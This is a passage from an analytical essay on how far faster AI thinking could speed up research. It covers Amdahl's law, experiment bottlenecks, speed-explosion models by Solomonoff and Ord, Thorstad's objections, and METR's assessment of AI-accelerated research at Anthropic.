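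The guide gives three reasons for the difference. A group needs a task it can split into parts, it loses time to communication, and it can't finish any single part faster than one member could. This suggests that a fast mind can do at least as well as a group with the same total thinking time. According to the guide, a possible exception is that people in a group know different things and try different approaches, but a single fast mind could also try varied approaches, one after another.

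One fast mind and a thousand ordinary ones would both have to wait for experiments to finish. Ten month-long experiments take ten months if each depends on the result of the one before. If they are independent, either could start all ten on the first day, provided there are ten laboratories.

History gives some evidence of what happens when the number of thinkers grows. A commenter on the guide counted the advances in four lists of important discoveries and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter attributed the fall to poor organisation, because scientists can't read or even notice most of what their colleagues publish. Another commenter, who worked on the material graphene, attributed it to the problems themselves, because each simple experiment is new only once and every later one in that field had been harder.

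The count is weak evidence, because people who compile lists of great discoveries may choose about the same number from each period, however much science there is. But how much a fast mind would help depends on which explanation is right. If the trouble is organisation, one mind that does the work of a thousand scientists and remembers all of it would avoid most of the loss. If the problems are getting harder, it would run into the same difficulty sooner.

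### Ways around the waiting

Amdahl's law assumes that the faster thinker carries out the same tasks as the slower one, but a mind with a thousand times as long to think might need fewer of them.

A faster thinker could choose better experiments. Genewein and colleagues suggest that more capable AI systems may need fewer experiments because they start with better hypotheses. Suppose one candidate drug in ten works, and a company tests them one at a time in four-year trials. On average, it needs ten trials, or 40 years, to find one that works. If more careful thought raises the success rate to one in five, the average falls to 20 years, even though each trial still takes four years. That saves much more time than the four months that instant thinking would save on a single trial.

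Research depends on good judgement, which is where current AI models are weakest. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answers. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. A port of a good scientist's brain would have her judgement and more time to use it, but its first impressions would be no better than hers.

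Simulation can replace some experiments. Genewein and colleagues point out that wherever a good simulator exists, faster computers can produce more data. They also name exceptions, such as new organisms and complex weather systems, which nobody can simulate precisely enough over long periods. Even a good simulation takes time to run, and a mind thinking at 10,000 times normal speed would experience a one-hour run as more than a year of waiting.

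Other work needs no experiments, or can use existing data. Genewein and colleagues list a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the advantage of quantum computers over ordinary ones, among their examples of recent AI work. A fast mind could also reanalyse old measurements, look for errors in published papers or compare thousands of designs before anyone builds one. These tasks are a substantial part of intellectual work, but they don't usually confirm a new drug or a new law of physics. As Genewein and colleagues say, an AI system may propose such a law at digital speed, but confirming it has to wait for chemical reactions and moving masses.

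### The speed explosion

The most dramatic prediction about fast thinking is that it would speed itself up. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described the idea mathematically in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996, which Hutter quotes. Suppose human engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once AI systems on those computers do the engineering, each doubling also doubles the speed of the engineers. The next two years of work take them one year, the two after that take six months, and so on. The total is

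2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, producing a mathematical *singularity*, a point at which a quantity becomes infinite in finite time. Hutter and others who discuss the model don't expect infinite speed, because physical limits would stop the process first. Twenty doublings would give a million-fold speed-up, already close to what heat and the speed of light allow for a port the size of a brain.

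The model leaves out manufacturing. If a factory needed six months to make the new chips after each design was finished, the designers could not shorten that time by thinking faster.

| Doublings completed | Speed of the designers | Years needed without a delay | Years needed with a six-month delay per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
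| 10 | About 1,000 | Just under 4 | 9 |
| 20 | About 1 million | Just under 4 | 14 |

With the delay, n doublings take about 4 + n/2 years once n is large. This total grows without limit, so speed never becomes infinite. Progress settles to one doubling every six months, which is still four times faster than the human engineers managed. If nothing else intervened, thinking would be a million times faster after 14 years.

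The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) proves a general version of this result in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the *generation time*. A singularity requires the improvements to add up to infinity while the generation times add up to a finite total. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, even one as short as a minute, there can be no singularity, however large the improvement in each cycle.

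Even if the generation time shrinks towards zero, the total time can grow without limit. Suppose the second generation of designers is twice as fast as the first, the third is three times as fast as the first, and so on. The cycles then take 2, 1, ⅔, ½, ... years, and their sum has no limit. If the speeds grow as 1, 4, 9, 16, ..., the sum is about 3.3 years. Ord credits Moravec with noticing this difference.

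Ord's result still allows growth to be faster than exponential without ever reaching a singularity, if each cycle brings a bigger improvement than the last. Ord considers this the default outcome when a feedback process speeds up more than exponentially. He also points out that some improvements need no factory. AI systems might make training more efficient or change their own software, which is much faster than building chips but still takes some time.

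### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect an intelligence explosion. He mainly attacks the claim that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but most of his objections also apply to a speed explosion.

He first argues that very fast growth rarely continues through many orders of magnitude, so a claim that it will happen needs strong evidence. World population grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at about 11 billion.

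Ideas also get harder to find. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than 40 drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies hired far more researchers and spent far more money. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from whoever works on them.

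This is a good objection to Solomonoff's model, which assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. But harder problems don't always slow progress if the workforce grows too. Ord gives a standard equation from economics:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of the AI systems and L is the amount of research labour. The constant δ measures how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is 1 if researchers never duplicate one another's work and lower if they do, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, making them twice as efficient doubles the labour, so L is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller.

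Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and doubles the workforce. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. Thorstad is right that difficulty will increase, but his examples don't show that it will increase faster than a workforce of machines would grow. Genewein and colleagues estimate that after a little over a year of growth in effective computing at the recent rate, 18 times as many artificial researchers could be run at the same cost. They add that this applies only to the thinking, since the researchers would still have to run experiments.

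Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is a form of Amdahl's law. If programmers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's components but not the rest, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. The objection is strongest when the slow tenth stays the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a case in which it shrinks, because AI systems gradually take over tasks that only people could do before. In that model, research capacity eventually grows either as fast as computing becomes more effective or as fast as the shrinking share of human-only tasks stops limiting research, whichever is slower. Progress accelerates only if that growth is fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. The main question is therefore how quickly AI can take over the remaining tasks, which depends on its range of abilities as well as its speed.

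Physical limits will end any intelligence explosion at some point. Thorstad notes that the transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together makes circuits overheat. These limits rule out infinite growth, but they are much weaker evidence against a thousandfold speed-up, because better software and specialised chips might still provide one even if transistors stop shrinking.

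Thorstad's last objection matters most for what fast thinking would achieve. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance. If ten times as much thinking brings one step of improvement, a million times as much brings only six. A fast mind would still finish a fixed task much sooner, but the quality of its best work might rise slowly.

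The value of those six steps depends on the field. In chess, a few steps separate a club player from a world champion. In weather prediction, they may extend reliable forecasts by a few days. In mathematics, one extra step may make a proof possible, so a steady improvement in ability could produce a sudden jump in results.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reviews criticism of this kind and concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that it is still credible that self-improving AI systems could change a great deal in a short time. This is a reasonable response to Thorstad, because his evidence is strong against growth through many orders of magnitude but much weaker against a few years of rapid acceleration.

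### A software translation in 2026

By 2026 AI systems were doing enough intellectual work for people to compare the speed of whole projects with these predictions. For example, AI agents translated Bun, a half-million-line program, in 11 days. This was close to an ideal case for fast thinking, because the agents never had to wait for customers or experiments.

The time the project took is a poor measure of how fast any one agent thought. If a line of code averages ten tokens, the finished program contains about 5 million. A single model writing 100 tokens a second could write that in 14 hours. The project took about 19 times as long, so most of the time must have gone into other work, such as reading the old code, reasoning, testing and correcting mistakes. Agents can do much of this work at the same time, so each extra agent shortens the project without making any agent faster.

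The speed-up also depends on how many people the agents are compared with. One programmer who finished 100 lines every working day would need about 20 years for the job, roughly 660 times as long as the agents took. If 20 such programmers could divide the work perfectly, they would need one year, and the agents would be only 33 times as fast. Neither figure measures the speed of thought. That would require timing one agent and one person on the same part of the job.

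### What a time horizon measures

People often read METR's best-known results as measurements of speed. METR gives models a large set of tasks and rates the difficulty of each by how long human testers need to finish it. A model's *time horizon* is the task length, in skilled human time, at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities useful for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

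A model's time horizon measures task length by how long a person would take, so a model with a 20-hour horizon might finish a 20-hour task in 20 minutes or in three days. A faster chip shortens the wait but doesn't change the horizon, as long as the model gives the same answers. Likewise, when the horizon doubles, models can handle longer tasks but don't necessarily think faster.

A model with a longer horizon can save more time on a project. A model limited to ten-minute tasks must wait for a person after each one. If the person takes ten minutes to check the work and assign the next task, making the model instant would at most halve the total time. A model that can work through a 20-hour task stops much less often. In Amdahl's law, a longer horizon raises p, the share of the work that is sped up, while faster hardware raises s, the speedup of that share. For much office work, raising p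 probably saves more time.

### Faster AI research at Anthropic

The most direct test of the speed explosion is whether AI is already speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's staff spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

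The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests of ability into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

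Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check how METR reached the 80% figure. The doubling is easier to believe because it also appears in the public part of the data, though its exact size is uncertain.

Doubling the pace of progress probably requires much more than twice as much research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains that models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Improving algorithms two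 to three times as fast then takes about four to nine times as much labour. Since the easiest ideas also run out sooner, she estimates roughly ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12 times.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it is better to picture each researcher living through ten days for every day outside than to picture ten researchers in place of one. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same effect by hiring any number of people, because large teams waste so much effort. But her comparison describes the size of the benefit rather than its source. AI agents help researchers partly by working quickly and partly by working in large numbers, and METR's estimate doesn't separate the two.

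Cotra's assumption about experiments leads to very different predictions from Amdahl's law when labour increases greatly. In her model, the speed at which algorithms improve grows with the square root of labour, so ten times as much labour makes them improve about three times as fast. Amdahl's law gives the same result if thinking takes up 76% of the work. With a million times as much labour, algorithms improve a thousand times as fast in Cotra's model, but never much more than four times as fast under Amdahl's law.

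Cotra's formula and Amdahl's law differ on whether extra thought can replace experiments. In Cotra's formula it always can, though each further replacement takes more thought, while in Amdahl's law it never can. Neither extreme is likely to be right. A researcher with more time can design a smaller experiment or learn more from an old one, but eventually she has to train the model and see what happens.

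Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that AI systems may fully automate their own improvement in less than a year. The finding is evidence against a low limit on acceleration, but a twofold acceleration is too small to rule out a fourfold limit, and METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. If algorithms improve ten times as fast as before while the computing power available for experiments grows at its old rate, the stricter version of the bottleneck objection will be wrong about AI research, although a drug trial would still take 44 months.
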